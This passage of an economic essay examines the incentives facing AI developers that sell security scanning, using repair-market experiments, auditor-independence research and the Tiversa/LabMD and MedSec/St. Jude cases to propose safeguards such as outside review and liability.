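Either of two rules should solve the problem. Under liability, the seller has to do a repair that works. Under verifiability, she may choose the wrong repair but has to bill for the one she did. Verifiability should work because sellers can attract buyers by charging 6 for the small repair and 10 for the large one. They then earn 4 on either repair, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one.

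The students played 16 rounds. In the basic version, where buyers could neither choose nor recognise their sellers, only liability worked:

| | No rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Too little repair, when the buyer needed the large one | 53% | Ruled out | 60% | Ruled out |
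| Too much repair, when the buyer needed the small one | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Charged for the large repair after doing the small one | 88% | 75% | Ruled out | Ruled out |

Under verifiability, only about 4% of sellers' price offers had equal profit margins on the two repairs, which would have removed the temptation to cheat. Sellers most often asked 6 for the small repair and 8 for the large one. At these prices, an honest seller would have shared the gains equally with the buyer. But the seller earned 4 points for a small repair and only 2 for a large one, so she had a reason to do a small repair when the buyer needed a large one.

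But the prices don't really explain why verifiability failed, because equal margins didn't make every seller honest either. When the prices were 4 and 8, sellers did an unnecessary large repair in 38% of cases. They made 2 points either way, but the large repair cut the buyer's gain from 6 points to 2. Dulleck and colleagues think many sellers cared about how the gains were divided, and that this explains both the unnecessary repairs and the rarity of equal margins. For example, some sellers may have disliked earning less than their customers.

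The experiment also tested competition and reputation. Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more buyers, but without any rule, competitive markets produced only 13% of the possible gains, no improvement on markets without competition. When buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds but not choose among them, 63% of buyers traded instead of 45%. Sellers overcharged less but did too little work about as often. The buyers may have trusted familiar sellers too much.

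Companies that buy AI scans can see the patches and choose between well-known sellers, but the sellers' contracts usually limit what they owe if the product fails. The version of the experiment closest to this market had verifiability, competition and reputation but no liability. Although 93% of buyers traded, they and the sellers achieved only 46% of the possible gains. Sellers did too little in 36% of the cases that needed a large repair and too much in 19% of those that needed a small one. Adding liability raised the gains to 93% of what was possible.

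These percentages don't carry over directly to software. The students played for about €14 each, and a company with a reputation to protect has much more to lose by cheating. Even with so little at stake and without any rule, 27% of sellers chose the right repair throughout. But the students who played buyers learned after every round whether the repair had worked. Of those who had received a sufficient repair, 57% traded in the next round, compared with 32% of those who had not. A software owner may never learn that a repair was inadequate, so she has less reason to leave a bad seller.

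Liability would also be harder to impose. A court would have to decide whether an attacker got in because the seller missed a flaw, a clinic never installed the patch, or an employee gave away a password. The sellers in the experiment always knew what was wrong, but AI models make mistakes. Dulleck and colleagues note that a seller who is unsure of the diagnosis and liable for doing too little has a reason to do too much. An AI developer that had to pay for every missed flaw would report anything remotely suspicious, and the customer's programmers would have to sort through it.

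### Computer shops and garages

Field experiments show how established businesses behave when they don't know anyone is testing them. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took identical computers to 61 Austrian repair shops, picked at random from 251. Each computer had one fault, a destroyed memory module, which should take at most half an hour to repair. Some customers said they needed a receipt, and others said they needed one because their insurance would pay.

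The repair cost €70.17 on average without insurance and €128.68 with it, according to the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016). Five shops did useless extra repairs for insured customers and charged them €200.58 on average. Most of the overall price difference came from working time. The 27 shops that stated their hours averaged 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 for insured ones. When the researchers asked 15 shops why, most chose the explanation that insured customers worry less about the cost.

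Companies often buy security in similar circumstances. The manager who orders a scan spends her employer's money, and an insurer may pay for repairs after a break-in. The seller could then bill for unnecessary tokens, as the shops could for unnecessary hours, since few managers will ask whether the scanner had to read the code six times. But an AI developer that publishes one price for everybody can't quote an insured customer a higher one, and its software has no information about who is paying unless somebody provides it. The developer could still sell everyone more scanning than they need, for example by making the most thorough scan the default. The free credits in Project Glasswing gave Anthropic less reason to do this, because it bore the computing costs itself until the credits ran out.

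For *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), the economist Henry Schneider loosened his Subaru's battery cable and drained some of the coolant before each of 40 garage visits. He told the mechanics that the car sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. Only 27 garages mentioned the cable, although it was an obvious cause of the problem he described, and only 11 mentioned the low coolant. Schneider also found that unnecessary repairs were common, and that garages did not give significantly better service to customers who seemed likely to come back than to those who seemed to be passing through.

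A missed fault could as easily result from carelessness or incompetence as from dishonesty, and the customer suffers either way. AI scanners will miss flaws for similar reasons, since a thorough search costs more than a quick one. A software owner can copy Schneider's method at little cost by planting twenty known flaws in a copy of her code, having several companies scan it and counting how many each one finds. The counts would help her choose a scanner, but she still would not know how many flaws remain.

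Reputation can also reward the wrong behaviour. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard 2001) found that Californian drivers, who had to have their cars' emissions inspected, were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The drivers wanted a certificate, so lenient inspectors kept more customers. A software company that needs a clean security report to win a contract may likewise prefer a lenient scanner. A company that fears an attack wants a strict scanner, but cannot easily tell whether a scanner is strict or exaggerates the flaws it finds.

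### What each way of charging rewards

In the laboratory, sellers chose the repair partly according to what it earned them. The same reasoning applies to the four obvious ways to charge for finding and fixing flaws:

| Charge | What it rewards | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Reading a lot of code, and reading it repeatedly | Efficiency, and whether anybody fixes the flaws |
| Per finding | Long lists and high severity ratings | False alarms, and help with repairs |
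| Per verified fix | Finished repairs, especially easy ones | Difficult flaws, and related flaws that the test doesn't cover |
| Flat subscription | Keeping the customer at low cost | Thorough searches for flaws that nobody would miss |

Anthropic charges for Claude Security by the token, so it earns nothing extra by calling a minor flaw critical, unless that leads the customer to order another scan. But it could earn more by using more tokens than a scan needs, just as a taxi driver with an accurate meter can earn more by taking a longer route when the passenger doesn't know the city. A customer can set a spending limit, but then has to guess how much scanning is enough.

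Paying per finding encourages false alarms, such as the chatbot-written reports that people send to open-source maintainers in the hope of rewards. If the buyer pays only for confirmed findings, false reports earn nothing, but the seller can still split one mistake into five findings or concentrate on flaws that are easy to confirm.

Paying for verified fixes comes closest to paying for protection, but a uniform price has the same defect as the students' prices. At $2,500 per fix, the seller earns $2,400 on an easy fix that costs it $100, but only $500 on a hard one that costs it $2,000. It will do the easy fixes first, even if the hard flaw is the one that would let an attacker into the hospital. Charging $600 for easy fixes and $2,500 for hard ones would equalise the profit, but the buyer would then have to trust the seller about which flaws are hard. She also needs someone independent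 to verify the fixes.

Under a flat subscription, the seller has no reason to exaggerate or run unnecessary scans, because extra work adds cost but no revenue. The danger is undertreatment. If another thorough search costs $3,000 and the customer would never notice its absence, the seller saves that money by skipping it. Competition won't prevent this if buyers judge scanners by price and convenience. But the seller also needs to give subscribers a reason to renew, so it may fill quiet months with minor findings.

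A subscription would work better with a warranty, under which the seller pays a fixed sum if an attacker uses a flaw in code the seller has scanned. The seller would then lose money by skipping a worthwhile search. This warranty is a limited form of the liability that worked in the laboratory. Both sides would have to agree in advance how to determine what the attacker used, and the seller would probably exclude customers who don't install patches.

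However the seller charges, the buyer can't easily check its judgment of severity. A large company could pay one firm for the diagnosis and another for the repairs, so that the first gains nothing from recommending extra work. With AI, the company would usually have to send its code to two developers, and it would lose some of the convenience of having one model find and patch the flaw.

### When leaks bring in customers

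The harm discussed so far falls on the buyer. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) argue that a seller of security information might also profit from harm to people who haven't bought anything. They had in mind companies such as iDefense, which paid people for reports of flaws and passed them on to subscribers. The alternative was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which collected reports from volunteers and warned everybody for free.

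Their model has four parties. An intermediary offers a reward for a flaw and sets a subscription fee. A well-meaning finder and a hacker then decide how hard to search for the flaw, and users of the software decide whether to subscribe. Most users would lose little in an attack, but a few would lose a great deal. If the finder discovers the flaw first, the intermediary protects its subscribers. It can then disclose the flaw responsibly or leak it, which lets the hacker attack users who haven't subscribed.

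Take a flaw that the finder would discover with a probability of 50% while the software is in use, and the hacker with a probability of 40%. By Kannan and Telang's formulas, there is a 30% chance that the hacker finds it first and attacks everyone. There is a 40% chance that the finder is first, but in only a quarter of those cases (10%) would the hacker have found the flaw later without help. A subscription therefore prevents an attack with a probability of 10% if the intermediary keeps the flaw secret from hackers, and 40% if it leaks. If the largest possible loss is $9 million, the most profitable fees are as follows:

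| | Chance of an attack on a subscriber | Chance of an attack on a non-subscriber | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 30% | 40% | $0.4 million |
| Leak | 30% | 70% | $1.6 million |

By leaking, the intermediary can charge four times as much for the same protection. Whether or not it leaks, it sets the fee so that only the third of users who would lose more than $4 million subscribe. The example holds everyone's effort fixed. In the full model, a higher reward makes the finder search harder, which discourages the hacker because he is less likely to find the flaw first. This makes subscribers safer, but the intermediary raises the fee to take that benefit from them. If the intermediary leaks, a higher reward also puts non-subscribers in more danger, because the finder is more likely to report the flaw and the hacker then learns of it.

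Kannan and Telang conclude that users are almost always worse off with an intermediary that is free to leak than with CERT alone, often even when volunteers report nothing and CERT has no warnings to give. An intermediary barred from leaking is better for users than CERT if volunteers report few flaws. If they report many, CERT is still better because it warns everybody and charges nothing. Unless volunteers already report enough, the best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded CERT that pays finders and shares their discoveries for free.

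The model assumes a single intermediary, one flaw and instant attacks. Kannan and Telang left testing it against data to later research, and it does not show that iDefense or anyone else leaked information about flaws.

An AI developer, by contrast, doesn't have to buy flaws from outsiders, because its own models find them, and it has rivals with similar models. If it leaked a flaw in a customer's private code, the leak would harm the customer and give nobody else a reason to subscribe. Leaks could bring in business only if they involved software that many organisations share, and Anthropic reports flaws in such software to the maintainers, whose patches protect everyone who uses it. Anthropic's free scans for open-source projects resemble the work of the publicly funded CERT, except that a company decides how much scanning to pay for.

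But unlike iDefense, an AI developer also sells general models that can help hackers. In the example, if better tools raise the hacker's chance of finding the flaw from 40% to 80%, the chance that a subscription without leaks prevents an attack rises from 10% to 20%. The best fee doubles to $0.8 million, even though the chance of an attack on a subscriber also doubles, from 30% to 60%. Barring leaks would not prevent this, because the developer has only sold its ordinary product.

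Disclosure deadlines can also have some of the effects of a leak. When a developer publishes a flaw before users have installed the patch, those users are in more danger and have more reason to buy protection. Anthropic's case for its shorter deadlines from 2027 would be easier to trust if the company did not also sell scans.

### How danger raises demand

Firms will pay more for scanning when the risk of a breach rises. Suppose a firm faces a 5% chance each year of a breach that would cost $10 million, an average loss of $500,000 a year. If scanning halves the chance, it saves the firm an average of $250,000 a year, and the firm will pay up to that much for it. If stronger models come into general use and raise the chance to 8%, the average loss rises to $800,000 and scanning is worth $400,000. The seller can then charge $150,000 more for the same scanner.

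Insurers have a similar interest. In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) argue that insurers might act to increase or maintain long-term risks, because their business can't exist without them. An AI developer with a security business might likewise be slow to support measures that would make scanning unnecessary, such as safer code from its own programming tools.

The extra demand is probably too small to determine when a frontier developer releases a model. With 10,000 customers like the firm in the example, a seller that could charge the full value would earn an extra $1.5 billion a year, about 2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Selling the model itself already gives the developer a much stronger reason to release it. For a company that sold only security, $1.5 billion could be most of its income.

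Competition reduces the gain further. If a scan costs $50,000 to run and several developers offer equally good ones, competition will push the price towards $50,000, whether the scan is worth $250,000 or $400,000 to the buyer. Greater danger then helps sellers mainly by bringing in smaller firms as customers. A firm that would lose $1.5 million in a breach would not pay $50,000 for a scan at the lower risk, when it is worth $37,500, but would at the higher risk, when it is worth $60,000. A developer that made the world more dangerous would also have to share these new customers with its rivals. Rasch and Waibel's study of German garages found that stronger competition reduced the incentive to overcharge, while financial trouble increased it. The temptation may therefore grow if AI developers struggle to pay for the computers they have ordered.

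Liability could remove the gain. When the risk rises from 5% to 8%, a firm with a scanner still loses $150,000 more a year on average, because its risk rises from 2.5% to 4%. A firm without one loses $300,000 more. A developer that had to pay for all these losses would gain nothing from its customers and lose money on everyone else. In practice, victims would struggle to prove which model an attacker had used, or that the attacker could not have succeeded with another.

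Reputation limits a developer's conduct more when outsiders can see that conduct. A developer caught leaking a flaw would lose customers across its whole business, so it has more to lose than a small security firm. But few customers will leave because a developer released a capable model at about the same time as its competitors, even if the releases together made attacks more common.

A developer also has to defend itself, because its models are worth stealing. It runs on much of the same open-source software as its customers, so a more dangerous internet raises its costs. This gives it a selfish reason to find flaws in that software and get them patched for everyone. The reason is weaker for software the developer doesn't use, such as the clinics' appointment system.

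## Earlier security firms that profited from flaws they found

Kannan and Telang's model describes a firm that can profit when strangers get hurt, but they had no real example. Two later American cases come close. The security firm Tiversa downloaded a laboratory's patient file, then tried to sell the laboratory its services. MedSec, a team of security researchers, tested a manufacturer's heart devices and took a share of the profits from a bet that the manufacturer's stock would fall. Both had found real weaknesses, and money seems to have affected what they did next.

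### Tiversa and LabMD

LabMD, a Georgia laboratory, tested patients' samples for cancer. From about 2005, its billing manager had LimeWire, a program for swapping music over the internet, on her work computer. She had set it to share everything in her documents folder, which by 2007 held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 people. Two to five million people were on the network at any time, and any of them could have downloaded the file.

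Tiversa, a Pittsburgh company that searched file-sharing networks for leaked documents, downloaded a LabMD file in February 2008 but did not tell LabMD until May. In the appeal ruling, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, Tjoflat (2018) recounts that Tiversa sent LabMD a proposed contract with its fees and claimed that it kept seeing people search for and download the file. The claim was untrue, and an administrative judge later called such claims Tiversa's "usual sales pitch". LabMD removed LimeWire, refused the offer and in July told Tiversa to deal with LabMD's lawyer.

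The following year the file reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and wanted information about companies with poor data security. Tiversa was in talks to be acquired and did not want the FTC to send it a formal demand, so it created an entity called the Privacy Institute, which received the demand and handed over the file.

LabMD's owner, Michael Daugherty, told TribLive that Tiversa's approach was a "shakedown racket". Tiversa's lawyer replied that LabMD hadn't known LimeWire was on its computer and that Tiversa's warning had allowed it to fix the leak. The warning did allow that, but Tiversa had waited three months to give it, while the file stayed open to anyone who looked for it.

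Richard Wallace, the Tiversa analyst who had downloaded the file, testified in 2015 after obtaining immunity from prosecution. He said that Tiversa's chief executive, Robert Boback, had told him to make it look as if the file had spread to the computers of identity thieves. He also said that Tiversa gave the FTC the names of companies that had refused to buy its services, hoping that fear of the FTC would change their minds. *Tiversa, Inc* (2015), a report by congressional staff for the chairman of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, explains that Tiversa could fake a file's spread by copying a file it had found on one computer and altering the data attached to the copies, so that they seemed to come from three other computers.

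The committee's staff made a graver allegation about Tiversa's dealings with the Open Door Clinic, which treated HIV patients near Chicago. They reported that Tiversa employees phoned patients, apparently to push the clinic into hiring the firm. When the clinic still refused, Tiversa allegedly gave its information to a lawyer, who sued the clinic on the patients' behalf. According to TribLive, Tiversa called the report's charges "100 percent false" and said Wallace could not be trusted, partly because of his arrests for drunk driving.

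The case against LabMD led to three rulings, which dealt with different questions:

| | Tiversa's claim that the file had spread | Was LabMD's security unlawful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative judge, November 2015 | Not credible | No, because the FTC's lawyers had not shown that harm was likely | Dismissed the complaint |
| The FTC's commissioners, July 2016 | False | Yes | Ordered LabMD to set up a security programme |
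| Appeals court, June 2018 | Repeated the judge's finding that it was untrue | Did not decide | Cancelled the order as too vague |

In *Initial Decision*, Chappell (2015) believed Wallace over Boback. He concluded that the FTC's lawyers had proved "at best" that harm was possible, according to the FTC's summary of the decision. By then the lawyers had stopped relying on Tiversa's claims, and the evidence showed only that Tiversa, a Dartmouth professor and the FTC had obtained the file.

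In *Opinion of the Commission*, Ramirez (2016) and the other commissioners took a broader view of harm, holding that a small chance of serious harm could be enough and that exposing people's medical details was harmful in itself. They also had plenty of evidence against LabMD that did not depend on Tiversa's word. At least six employees used "labmd" as their password, and an independent firm that tested seven of LabMD's servers in 2010 found urgent or critical vulnerabilities on four. LabMD never notified the 9,300 people whose data it had exposed.

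The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's security was unfair to consumers. It cancelled the order because the FTC had told LabMD to make its security "reasonable" without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing, and LabMD could have faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation. The court did not rule on Tiversa's motives. LabMD had stopped testing samples more than four years before the ruling.

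Both the judge and the commissioners who overruled him found that Tiversa had exaggerated the danger to win a customer. It is less certain that Tiversa reported LabMD as punishment. The evidence for that motive is mainly Wallace's testimony, and the FTC had been in contact with Tiversa since 2007, months before Tiversa found the file. Patients benefited when LabMD closed the leak, but they would have benefited more if Tiversa had told LabMD about it in February.

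### MedSec and St. Jude Medical

MedSec found security flaws in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers and defibrillators. According to Bloomberg's *US hacking firm teams up with short seller* (2016), MedSec did not warn the manufacturer. In May 2016 it contacted Carson Block, who ran the investment firm Muddy Waters, and proposed that he bet against St. Jude's shares. MedSec would supply the evidence, and its fee would rise as the shares fell.

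To make such a bet, called a short sale, an investor borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Muddy Waters published its report on 25 August. That afternoon St. Jude's shares were down 5.47% at $77.39 (Cardiovascular Business (2016)), so they had been worth about $81.87. An investor who had sold a million borrowed shares at that price could have bought them back for a profit of about $4.5 million. By the following Monday evening the price had recovered to $79.45, which would have cut the profit to $2.4 million. Abbott had agreed to buy St. Jude for about $85 a share (Fortune (2016)). If the investor had waited until the purchase went through at that price, she would have lost $3.1 million. The bet therefore paid best if the news frightened other investors quickly or threatened the purchase.

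Muddy Waters said that attackers with little skill could reach the implants through patients' home monitors, according to IEEE Spectrum, and put the possible cost of lawsuits at $6.4 billion. It also predicted that St. Jude would lose close to half its revenue for about two years and said the company should recall its devices, as Fierce Biotech (2016) reported. It left the technical details out of the report, which made the flaws harder for attackers to exploit, and said it also wanted to inform patients and their doctors (Hedge Fund Alpha).

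St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" (Newmarker, *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report*). It said the researchers had tested outdated software, and in September it sued both firms, alleging that they had spread false information for profit (Fortune, *St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters*, 2016). Researchers at the University of Michigan doubted one of the demonstrations. They saw the same error messages on a healthy device whose wires weren't connected to a heart. But in October the security firm Bishop Fox, in a report for the defendants, called their security claims "by and large, accurate" (Lincoln Daily News).

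In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) confirmed the main security claim, that an attacker could use flaws in the home monitor to drain an implant's battery or make it deliver the wrong pacing or shocks. The manufacturer released a patch for the monitor the same day. In August the FDA approved an update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, which a doctor could install in about three minutes without surgery. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attacker. Muddy Waters was broadly right about the flaws, though it had greatly overstated how hard they would be to repair.

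Patients waited four and a half months after the report for the first patch, knowing that their implants had a flaw they could not fix. The FDA advised them to keep using the home monitors, which can alert doctors to heart problems, because the benefit outweighed the risk. If MedSec had told St. Jude in May and allowed the usual 90 days, the deadline would have come in August, about when Muddy Waters published.

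MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said she had feared St. Jude would ignore a private report. Her fear had some basis, since in April 2017 the FDA criticised the company, by then part of Abbott, for underrating risks that an outside assessment had identified in 2014. Publicity may have made the company act faster, so patients probably gained overall. But MedSec could have pressured St. Jude by setting a deadline, without taking payments that rose as the shares fell.

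### Could an AI developer do the same?

Payment could have influenced the two firms at four steps. The last column gives Anthropic's rules for flaws that it finds itself:

| Step | Tiversa | MedSec | Anthropic's disclosure policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Companies that might become customers | A company with shares to bet against | No rule on which authorised targets to choose |
| Timing | Waited three months | Waited for Muddy Waters to place its bet | Aims to tell maintainers as soon as possible |
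| Rating the danger | Invented downloads | Forecast a collapse in revenue | Usually accepts the maintainer's rating |
| Telling people | LabMD, then the FTC | An investor, then the public | Maintainers first, then an outside coordinator if they don't answer within 15 days |

Anthropic's policy would rule out most of what MedSec did, as well as Tiversa's long wait. It allows Anthropic to search private software only with permission. But Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it, and allows itself to depart from the timetable for "various reasons". OpenAI gave itself even more freedom over timing in 2025, when it chose not to set rigid deadlines for the flaws it reports. This helps maintainers who need time, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a delay is justified or just suits the company.

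Anthropic could also follow Tiversa's example in part without breaking its policy. For example, it could find a severe flaw in an open-source program that a hospital group uses and report it to the maintainers. The next day, a salesperson could offer the hospitals Claude Security, mentioning that Anthropic has found severe flaws in programs they rely on. The claim would be true and the maintainers would have their free report, but the hospitals couldn't judge the danger because the details would still be secret. A promise not to use unpublished flaws in sales would prevent this, but the policy doesn't include one.

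The policy doesn't apply to flaws that customers find with Anthropic's models. A vetted security firm with access to Mythos could find a flaw in a manufacturer's product and bet against the manufacturer's shares, as MedSec did. Anthropic could withdraw the firm's access afterwards, but that would be a small penalty if the firm had already made millions. Now that Anthropic is listed, it could profit without such a bet, because its own shares might rise after an alarming announcement about flaws that only its models can find.

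### The ban on auditors' consulting

In 2002 Congress dealt with a similar conflict, in which accounting firms sold advice to the same companies they audited. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling eight kinds of service to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial computer systems. Auditors may still sell these companies tax advice if a committee of independent directors approves it in advance.

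The ban changed what auditors sell. Non-audit services fell from roughly half of what companies paid their auditors in 2002 to about a fifth a decade later. Some firms still broke the rules. In 2019, PwC paid $7.9 million to settle charges that included selling a client a forbidden service.

The evidence that the ban made audits more honest is much weaker. *The Relation Between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditor were more likely to just meet or beat profit forecasts, a possible sign of manipulated accounts. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between corrections to company accounts and two of the services that Congress banned, and companies that bought tax advice from their auditor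 had to make fewer corrections. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) reviewed 25 studies, most of which had found no harm from combining auditing with other services. Later improvements are hard to credit to the ban because the same law also created a regulator to inspect audits.

The comparison with software repairs is imperfect because an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to overlook problems, whereas a firm that sells repairs has a reason to exaggerate them. But the finding on tax advice suggests that a firm that already knows a company's books may do related work better. Similarly, a model that has just traced a flaw through a program is well placed to propose the patch, and a complete ban on selling both services would lose that advantage. A narrower ban could apply only to unsolicited reports, requiring the finder to wait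 until the flaw was patched or public before using it to sell anything.

Sarbanes-Oxley also left a more basic conflict in place, since companies still choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested an alternative at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Normally each plant hired the auditor who measured its pollution. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

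### Safeguards for flaws that AI finds

The two cases and the research on auditors suggest five safeguards, none of them fully in place:

| Safeguard | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Disclosure never depends on a purchase | Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software without requiring a purchase, but makes no explicit promise |
| Free reports for those who can't pay | In force for open-source projects that Anthropic scans; absent for most other software |
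| Outside checks of findings | In force for some findings |
| Audited figures | Absent; companies have promised audits only of their safety controls |
| Liability for bad fixes | No special rule for AI developers; wider EU rules on defective software due in December 2026 |

An explicit promise that disclosure won't depend on a purchase would cost Anthropic little. It would be most useful for private software, where a single owner might become a customer, as LabMD might have. Free reports cost more, and those Anthropic provides, through OSS Scanner and otherwise, cover only open-source projects. A small company that makes private software for clinics and can't afford a scan therefore gets no report.

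Anthropic chose the outside firms that review its findings, and most of its reports go out without their review. A fund that all developers paid into could assign the checkers at random, as in Gujarat. The firms' work already helps detect exaggeration. Anthropic (2026) keeps separate severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainers. It includes the first two in the description behind each hash, if they exist when it calculates the hash, so it can't quietly change those ratings later. Once it publishes the flaws, anyone can count how often Claude rated them too high.

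The totals are harder to check. In November Anthropic lowered three of them, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, mainly because it had counted many flaws twice. To its credit, it disclosed the correction itself. But outsiders could not have found the duplicates while the flaws were secret, so they had relied on the higher figures for a month.

Liability matters because even a good repair can do damage. Abbott warned doctors of a 0.003% chance that the pacemaker update would completely disable a device, which would have meant about 14 failed pacemakers if all 465,000 patients had received it. In the laboratory experiments, liability did more than anything else to make sellers repair properly, but AI developers can argue that a person approved the patch. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026,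 makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective software. It doesn't cover a business's lost income, so it would help a patient with a failed pacemaker more than a clinic that lost a week's bookings.

The 2026 proposals by Amodei, the AI Futures Project and the signatories of the White House Accord would all bring outside evaluators or auditors into AI companies. None is aimed at a company that sells repairs for flaws it finds, but an auditor already inside Anthropic could check its flaw counts with fairly little work. About 31,600 of its candidate flaws have had no outside review. By checking a random sample of 400, the auditor could estimate what share are real to within about five percentage points. At four hours per flaw, this would take one person less than ten months.
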